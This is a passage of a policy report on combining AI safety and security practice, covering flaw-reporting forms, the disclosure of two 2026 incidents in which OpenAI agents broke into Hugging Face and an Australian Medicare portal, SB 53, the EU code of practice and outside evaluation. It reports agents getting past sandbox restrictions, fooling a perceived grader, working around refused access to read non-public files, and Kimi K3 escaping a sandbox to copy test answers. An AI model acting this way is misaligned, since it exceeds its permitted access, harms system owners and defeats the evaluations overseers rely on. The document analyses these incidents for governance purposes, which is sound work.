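The researcher who found the hospital's problem might not know where to report it. The CVE programme defines a vulnerability as a weakness that someone could exploit to damage a system's confidentiality, integrity or availability. Bias generally doesn't fit that definition. Cattell and colleagues proposed a parallel process for "flaws", which they define as unexpected behaviour outside the intent and scope of a model's design. Developers would have to document that intent and scope in some detail, so that others could tell when a model departed from them.

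Flaws in AI models can be much harder to confirm than ordinary software bugs. Everyone expects a spam filter to miss some messages, so a report of one missed message is nearly useless, but a report of a reliable way past the filter is valuable. Other mistakes are unacceptable even once. A collection of reports can also mislead. If patients whose disease a hospital's model missed pool their cases, every case will be a miss, however good the model is. To judge the model, somebody also has to count the similar scans it read correctly.

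A developer could use this uncertainty to dismiss a valid complaint as part of the normal error rate. Cattell and colleagues therefore wanted an independent panel to settle disputes. They also wanted a way to extend a model's official scope to common uses that its developer hadn't foreseen. Otherwise a developer could reject a complaint about a chatbot's medical advice by saying that the chatbot wasn't intended for that use.

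A flaw in one model may exist in others. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025) recommends centres that would pass reports of flaws to whoever needed them. Meta, for example, could subscribe to reports about its Llama 3.3 model, and a government agency to reports about cybersecurity. The paper also recommends legal protection for researchers who test systems in good faith.

Developers have adopted only part of this. *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared 12 systems for reporting AI flaws and incidents, including those of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Eight coordinated with other organisations, nine allowed public disclosure, and only three let people report anonymously. The shortest form had seven fields and the longest had 53. Many AI researchers didn't know which systems existed. The paper found little evidence that developers shared reports with competitors, even when the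 competitors' models might have had the same flaw.

Longpre and some of the same colleagues had called for better reporting in 2025, and their new paper presents a shared form, also called FLARE-AI. The form accepts every kind of flaw. People first report whether the flaw has already caused harm, whether someone with bad intentions could use it, and whether it involves child sexual abuse material. Their answers determine which questions come next, so someone reporting a biased medical model doesn't have to describe an attacker. If the flaw involves child sexual abuse material, the form directs people to the proper authorities, because even possessing the evidence may be illegal.

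Someone who completes the form can download the report or send it to several organisations at once. Several of these organisations, including CERT and MITRE, helped design the form, and some have committed to receiving reports. Longpre and colleagues leave to future research whether people now report more flaws or developers fix them faster. They also warn that a central collection of unfixed flaws could attract attackers. The form reduces this danger by not storing reports by default.

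These proposals suggest that one reporting system can serve both fields, as long as it treats dangerous details differently. When OpenAI's agents carried out two break-ins in 2026, there was no established system for such cases.

### Two disclosures in 2026

The first dates in the table come from OpenAI's August report on the Hugging Face attack and from Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach*, which describes emails and text messages released to the Australian parliament. In the Medicare breach, the agent broke into a website that publishes statistics on Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme.

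| | Hugging Face | Medicare statistics portal |
|---|---|---|
| Break-in | 11–13 July | 19 June |
| OpenAI discovered it | 19–20 July | By 12 August |
| The system's owner learned of it | By 16 July, without OpenAI's help | 11 September, on reading an email OpenAI had sent the day before |
| The public learned of it | 16 July, from Hugging Face | Late September, from the Australian government |

OpenAI's main failure at Hugging Face was not noticing the attack as it happened, so OpenAI couldn't have warned the company. It publicly acknowledged its agents' role before the end of July. But its staff had seen agents get past their restrictions in late May and again in the weeks before the attack. An airline would treat such events as near misses. Reporting them to other laboratories might have been useful, since Anthropic's models also caused incidents during testing that year.

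Most of the delay in the Medicare case was between OpenAI discovering the break-in and disclosing it. Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal* reports that OpenAI found the break-in during a review it began after the Hugging Face attack. OpenAI then took 29 days to contact Services Australia, the agency responsible for the portal. ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’* reports that OpenAI attributed the delay to "validating and investigating the facts". Prime Minister Anthony Albanese also called the way OpenAI gave notice unacceptable, because it had written to a public mailbox.

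OpenAI's explanation is partly understandable, since it was reviewing billions of test and training runs and a false alarm would have wasted the agency's time. But Services Australia's staff began checking the flaw on a Monday, confirmed it the next day and took the portal offline that evening. OpenAI had no reason under security's rules to keep the agency waiting, because coordinated disclosure means telling the people who can fix a flaw while keeping it secret from possible attackers.

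Albanese's complaint about the mailbox is partly unfair. The agency had set it up to receive security tips, and writing to such an address is the normal first step in reporting a flaw. Nobody looked at the email for almost 36 hours. But OpenAI was also reporting that its own agent had already used the flaw to read non-public files. A system's owner needs to hear about a break-in quickly to check for damage, so OpenAI should probably have telephoned as well.

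The government had its own reasons for secrecy. On 18 September, Services Australia's head of information security, Garrett McDonald, said he would ask OpenAI to publish nothing without "mutual agreement". The portal had already been offline for three days, so an announcement was unlikely to help anyone attack it, although the agency was still checking its logs. Staff in the minister's office also worried that OpenAI might announce the incident first.

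Australia's AI Safety Institute had the most interest in why an agent had broken in, but it was among the last to know. It learned of the break-in only on 19 September, nine days after OpenAI's email. When an official in the minister's office asked McDonald whether he had involved the institute, he replied that the agency had concentrated on verifying the problem, limiting it and looking for any others. The security staff protected the computers, but the delay is the clearest support in the documents for the worry about security's habits of secrecy.

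The institute could have studied the agent's behaviour without learning how to attack the portal. OpenAI had asked the agent to research medical spending, and when websites refused it information, it found a way around the refusal. That warning would have been useful to other developers in August, and OpenAI could have given it without naming the portal.

### What the law lets developers withhold

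California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, requires large developers of advanced AI to publish how they manage catastrophic risks. Developers may remove passages to protect trade secrets, their own cybersecurity, public safety or national security. If they do, they must keep the full text for five years and describe what kind of information they removed and why, as far as they can without revealing it.

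The law handles incidents more like NASA does. Developers normally have 15 days after discovering a "critical safety incident" to report it to the state's Office of Emergency Services. The reports are exempt from public records requests, but from 2027 the office must publish an anonymised summary each year. A developer can therefore report a failure to the state without revealing the details to attackers, but other developers may wait a long time for a fairly general lesson.

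The European Union also distinguishes between what regulators see and what the public sees. Under its AI Act, developers of the most powerful general-purpose models must report serious incidents to the European Commission's AI Office, which has to protect confidential information. A voluntary code of practice for complying with the Act lets developers leave details out of their public summaries if publishing them would weaken a model's safeguards or reveal sensitive commercial information, but the AI Office receives fuller versions.

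Protecting trade secrets has little to do with stopping attackers, so a developer could invoke these exemptions for commercial reasons. Neither set of rules gives the public an easy way to tell whether a removal was justified. The European approach is somewhat better in this respect because an official can compare the public summary with the fuller document.

For the 2026 incidents, the definition of an incident probably mattered more than any exemption. Under SB 53, most kinds of critical safety incident must involve death, injury or a catastrophic risk that has already caused harm. The exception is when a model deceives its developer to get around controls in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk. The July attack might qualify, since the agents tried to fool what they believed was a grader, but lawyers could argue about how much it increased the risk. The Medicare break-in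 probably didn't qualify, in which case OpenAI had no duty to report it under SB 53 and needed no exemption to withhold information about it.

### Where the two norms differ

| Information | Usual practice in safety | Usual practice in security |
|---|---|---|
| What happened and who was harmed | Share it widely | Tell the people affected at once and the public later |
| How often a system fails in ordinary use | Share it | Usually no objection |
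| How a safeguard works | Share it | Share it if the safeguard would survive, but keep any keys secret |
| How to exploit an unfixed flaw | Explain the cause in full | Withhold the method until there is a fix |
| Who reported the problem | Often keep this secret | Often give the person credit |

The two fields disagree most about whether to disclose how to exploit an unfixed flaw, and the disagreement usually lasts only until somebody fixes it. In the meantime, the developer can say that a problem exists and how customers can protect themselves. For example, a payments company can stop its agent from paying unfamiliar accounts without seeing the hidden instructions that fool the agent.

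If a flaw can't be fixed, the disagreement may be permanent. A jailbreak that gets weapons instructions from a downloadable model could remain dangerous for as long as people keep copies, and ordinary users can't protect themselves by knowing how it works. That is a strong reason to give the method only to developers and officials who can use it to build safer models or prepare other defences. But the developer of the flawed model shouldn't make that decision alone, because secrecy would also protect its reputation.

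## What joint safety and security rules for AI combine in practice

Some rules for advanced AI already cover safety and security together. The most detailed are in a chapter called "Safety and Security" by Samwald, Bengio and colleagues (2025), in *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*. Companies can follow the code to show that they comply with the European Union's AI Act, and this chapter applies only to the most advanced general-purpose models. Companies that sign it make ten commitments:

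| Commitment | Main duty | Joint or separate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Write a framework for managing the risks | Joint |
| 2 | Identify the risks | Joint |
| 3 | Analyse the risks | Joint |
| 4 | Decide whether the risks are acceptable | Joint |
| 5 | Take safety measures | Safety only |
| 6 | Take security measures | Security only |
| 7 | Report on each model to the EU's AI Office | Joint |
| 8 | Assign responsibility for the risks | Joint |
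| 9 | Report serious incidents | Joint |
| 10 | Keep records and publish summaries | Joint |

### The joint steps

Every company must consider four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control over a model; large cyberattacks; and the manipulation of many people or of powerful ones. Some of these can arise without an attacker, since loss of control can result from misalignment and the weapons category includes accidents as well as attacks. Companies must also consider other dangers, such as discrimination, but they may conclude that these are not serious or widespread enough to need further work.

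For each risk, the company estimates how likely and how severe the harm would be. It then compares the model with "tiers", mainly capability levels it has defined in advance, and adds a safety margin. It may continue developing or selling the model only if the risk is acceptable. If not, it must take safety measures, security measures or both, and repeat the assessment.

The drafters called part of this work "risk modelling" to avoid confusion between the broad use of "threat modelling" and its specific meaning in cybersecurity.

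### Where the code separates them

Commitments 5 and 6 involve different jobs, and a specialist in one could know little about the other. Under Commitment 5, companies try to make a model less likely to do harm. They might remove dangerous material from its training data, train it to refuse certain requests, or release it first to a small group of users. Under Commitment 6, they protect the model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, from theft and leaks. They have to keep a register of every copy, encrypt the copies and restrict who can access them.

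Companies must also say which attackers their security is meant to stop. These must include outside groups with no existing access to the company, comparable to ten experienced professionals who spend several months and up to €1 million on the attack. This requirement resembles the design basis threat at a nuclear plant. The code gives no such figures for people who try to jailbreak a model.

A company that publishes a model's weights no longer has to protect them from theft, since anyone can download them. It must still take safety measures, because the model can still do harm. This is a practical reason to keep the security and safety commitments separate.

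Even so, each commitment requires knowledge of the other field. Safety measures have to withstand deliberate attempts to get around them, so their designers need to know about attackers. The code counts AI models as possible "insider threats", so security staff must think about misalignment. The same list of protections includes both background checks on employees and sandboxes around models.

The two commitments may leave a gap. The sandboxes are meant to stop a model from copying its own weights out of the company, but the agents in July 2026 broke into someone else's computers. The examples of safety measures don't mention sandboxes. A company should notice the danger in the joint assessment, since loss of control is one of the four required risks, but each team could then assume that the other was responsible for containing the agents.

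### One incident report for both

Incident reporting is more fully merged. The deadline depends on the harm, and a report doesn't need an attacker:

| What the model helped to cause | Deadline for the first report |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, including a model copying itself out | 5 days |
| A person's death | 10 days |
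| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of laws protecting fundamental rights | 15 days |

A breach must be reported sooner than a death, perhaps because the breach may still be spreading. The initial report covers who was harmed and the events that led to the harm, and a later report explains the cause. This is close to the solution suggested earlier, in which everyone reports the harm and only some people answer questions about attackers.

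The deadlines have two weaknesses that matter for the incidents of 2026. They start only when a company learns that its model was involved, so a company that monitors its agents badly can report late without missing a deadline. And the company has to tell the authorities, but not the owner of the computers. A five-day deadline alone would not have made OpenAI warn Services Australia any sooner.

### One threshold with two sets of safeguards

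The code requires each company's framework to describe the safety and security measures that will apply at each tier. For example, when Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, one threshold in its policy at the time was the ability to significantly help people with only a basic technical background make and use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Anthropic could not rule out that the model had reached this threshold, so it applied the stricter safeguards as a precaution.

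The first set of safeguards limited what customers could do. Additional AI systems, called classifiers, checked what users typed and what the model wrote, and blocked material that could help with such weapons. Anthropic also paid outsiders to look for jailbreaks that got past the classifiers.

The second set protected the weights. Anthropic used more than 100 security controls, some of which required a second person to approve access. It also limited how fast data could leave the computers that held the weights. Because the weights are very large, this limit would make copying them take a long time, which would give staff a better chance of noticing a theft.

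It makes sense for one threshold to trigger both, because a terrorist could get the same help by fooling the classifiers or by stealing the weights and running the model without classifiers. The teams blocking these two routes need to agree on how dangerous the model is, but they can then do most of their work separately.

### Google DeepMind's division of the risks

Google DeepMind's 2025 paper *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* plans for artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as skilled people. Rohin Shah and his co-authors divide the dangers into misuse, misalignment, mistakes and "structural risks", which arise when many people, organisations and AI systems interact and none is clearly at fault.

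To prevent misuse, they recommend identifying a model's dangerous capabilities, then restricting access to them, protecting the weights and monitoring users. To guard against misalignment, they recommend that developers first try to build a model with the right aims, partly by using AI to help people judge its work. Developers should also limit and monitor the model as they would an untrusted insider, in case that fails.

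This merges safety and security more closely than the EU code does, because the second line of defence applies security methods directly to a safety problem. The same monitoring system might detect a criminal customer or a misbehaving agent. But the first line of defence has no equivalent in protecting a model from thieves.

The paper gives much less attention to the other two dangers, leaving mistakes largely to ordinary safety engineering and structural risks to other kinds of work. This is a reasonable way to limit a long technical paper, but it means a plan with both "safety" and "security" in its title concentrates on the two dangers that involve something like an adversary. Critics of a security framing could fairly cite the paper as an example of that focus.

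In the code, Anthropic's safeguards and this paper, people assess the danger jointly and then use largely separate remedies. Scientists who responded to the incidents of 2026 reasoned similarly. InfoCom's *Έκκληση επιστημόνων για απομόνωση μοντέλων AI μετά τις παραβιάσεις σε δοκιμές* (2026), a Greek news report, describes an open letter with 499 signatures, including those of Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio. The letter treats the break-ins as failures of both the models' behaviour and basic cybersecurity. It calls for more alignment research to address the models' behaviour and stronger isolation to improve security, starting with test environments that have no internet connection by default.

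### OpenAI's board committee

Oversight is easier to merge than technical work. OpenAI created a Safety and Security Committee in May 2024 and made it an independent committee of the board that September, with the computer scientist Zico Kolter as chair. It can delay a model's release until OpenAI has dealt with the committee's concerns. Kolter told the Associated Press in November 2025 that the committee's subjects ranged from the security of model weights to chatbots' effects on mental health.

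This arrangement fits Commitment 8 of the EU code, which allows either a board committee or an independent body to oversee a company's most serious risks. The code also suggests that a senior executive who doesn't run research or products should monitor how the company manages those risks. It doesn't require separate overseers for safety and security. Assigning these responsibilities is the part of Commitment 8 that most needs clarification, so the European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) provides a detailed checklist for doing so.

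A joint committee could settle conflicts that neither team can settle alone, such as whether to delay a release while security staff repair a test environment. Too little information is public to show whether OpenAI's committee does this. OpenAI has said that the committee reviewed the safety assessment of its o1 model in 2024. When the Associated Press asked whether the committee had ever stopped a release or required changes, Kolter declined to answer because its proceedings were confidential.

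### Inspect as a shared tool

If safety and security staff can use the same tools, a merger should be cheaper. Inspect, which the British institute released as open-source software in 2024, is a good case for checking this. An Inspect test consists mainly of a set of tasks, a procedure for running the model on them, and a scorer for the results. The model can use tools inside a sandbox, and Inspect records the model's actions.

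People use Inspect for both safety and security work. Some safety tests measure whether an agent will carry out harmful requests or whether a model's answers show social bias. A security test called AgentDojo measures whether hidden instructions can take over an agent. Other tests give models hacking exercises, which help safety staff judge how useful a model would be to criminals and help security staff judge what its agents might do to the company's own computers.

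People using the software have to choose what to test and how to interpret the result. Suppose a company uses Inspect to test its invoice agent on 1,000 ordinary invoices, and the agent pays 998 correctly. The average helps the company estimate its losses from mistakes. If the company instead tests 1,000 ways of hiding instructions in an invoice and two of them work, the score is again 99.8%, but a fraudster needs only one of the two. The company can run both tests with the same program, but it needs different expertise to write the tasks and to judge which result is a serious problem.

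Many other tools belong mainly to one side. Security staff use intrusion detectors, encryption and access controls, all of which the EU code includes among its protections for model weights. Safety researchers examine a model's internal workings and study how much it improves people's ability to do something dangerous.

Shared software can also have shared weaknesses. InfoCom reports that Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, got around the restrictions of a sandbox based on the British institute's testing framework and copied the answers to a test from GitHub. A flaw like this is a security problem, and it could also inflate a model's score on a safety test.

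### Enforcement since August 2026

Signing the code is voluntary, but complying with the law behind it is mandatory. The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists 21 signatories, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft. Elon Musk's xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta isn't on the list.

The Commission's AI Office gained the power to enforce the law on these models on 2 August 2026. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* reports that the office sent its first formal requests for information on 29 August. One set covered both safety and security, along with outside evaluation and the monitoring of models already on sale. The security questions included whether models run in environments they can't break out of, according to *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026). The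 Commission has therefore treated the containment of agents as a security matter, while the code leaves some doubt about where it belongs.

Lawyers disagree about whether the law covers models that a company is still testing. Some argue that it doesn't, which would exclude the events that led to the July break-in. A Commission official quoted in Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* said that the Commission would not apply the rules during testing, but that they would apply once a model got out and affected the EU market, as happened with Hugging Face. If that is right, the law would cover a badly built sandbox only after a model had escaped from it. The code is stricter, because its signatories agree to manage risks throughout development.

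The reporting system has also had trouble. In Lisbon in November 2026, Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, said companies had filed incident reports but the Commission still had no overall picture. According to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026), the Commission had learned of some incidents from the press. Virkkunen added that companies sometimes didn't know what their own agents were doing, which is the first weakness in the code's deadlines.

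Diário de Notícias' *Bruxelas quer mais explicações da OpenAI e da Anthropic sobre ataques* reports that on 6 November the Commission sent OpenAI and Anthropic further questions about how many incidents there had been, which models had caused them and how the companies had changed their practices. The Commission was still analysing the companies' answers to its August requests, so it had not yet decided whether anyone had broken the rules.

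The code combines safety and security, but the Commission keeps separate staff for each. Before the enforcement powers began, Pisonero Hernández reported in the news service Agence Europe that 40 of the AI Office's 140 staff worked on AI safety. The department that contains the office has a separate cybersecurity unit, which gets help from the EU's cybersecurity agency.

### Whether outsiders have tested these arrangements

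The code requires some outside scrutiny, which it also divides between safety and security. Independent evaluators test what a model can do and whether its safety measures work, while security reviewers check the protection of its weights. Both sets of results go into one report to the AI Office. The code also notes that evaluation and security can conflict, because evaluators may need deep access to a model, and that access creates another way for the model to leak.

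Independent evaluation is also limited because companies choose much of what they are measured against. Martino Lena (2026), in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices*, points out that developers partly decide what counts as safe and when to stop testing. She proposes a public list of these choices so that officials could at least compare them. Without one, two companies could follow the same joint process and reach different conclusions because one had set its tiers higher.

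Evaluators have also had too little access. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that testing a finished model could not have caught the problem behind the Hugging Face attack, because the problem arose much earlier in development. Apollo wants evaluators to work inside companies with the same access as employees, so that they can also examine how staff respond to warnings. Apollo sells evaluations, so it would benefit from this, but the alert OpenAI missed in June supports the argument.

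In November 2026 OpenAI announced that four organisations, including Apollo and METR, would assess its models and safeguards. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) found that the assessors' access fell short of what OpenAI had promised. METR's assessment will be narrower than METR had proposed, and OpenAI will choose which staff Apollo can speak to. Mother Jones' parent company is suing OpenAI, but the article's criticism relies largely on statements by OpenAI and the assessors. The companies and evaluators have also argued about what evaluators can publish. In Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*, two people said OpenAI and Anthropic had sought significant control over this. Anthropic said this didn't accurately describe all of its discussions, and OpenAI said it only redacts confidential information.

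None of these assessments compares a joint arrangement with separate ones. The investigation by Wijk and colleagues comes closest to an independent evaluation of OpenAI's arrangements, but they had agreed not to examine how well its safeguards had worked. The new assessors may learn more, but OpenAI can withhold information from Apollo because of "security risks". If it does so often, its security rules will limit what outsiders can find out about its safety.
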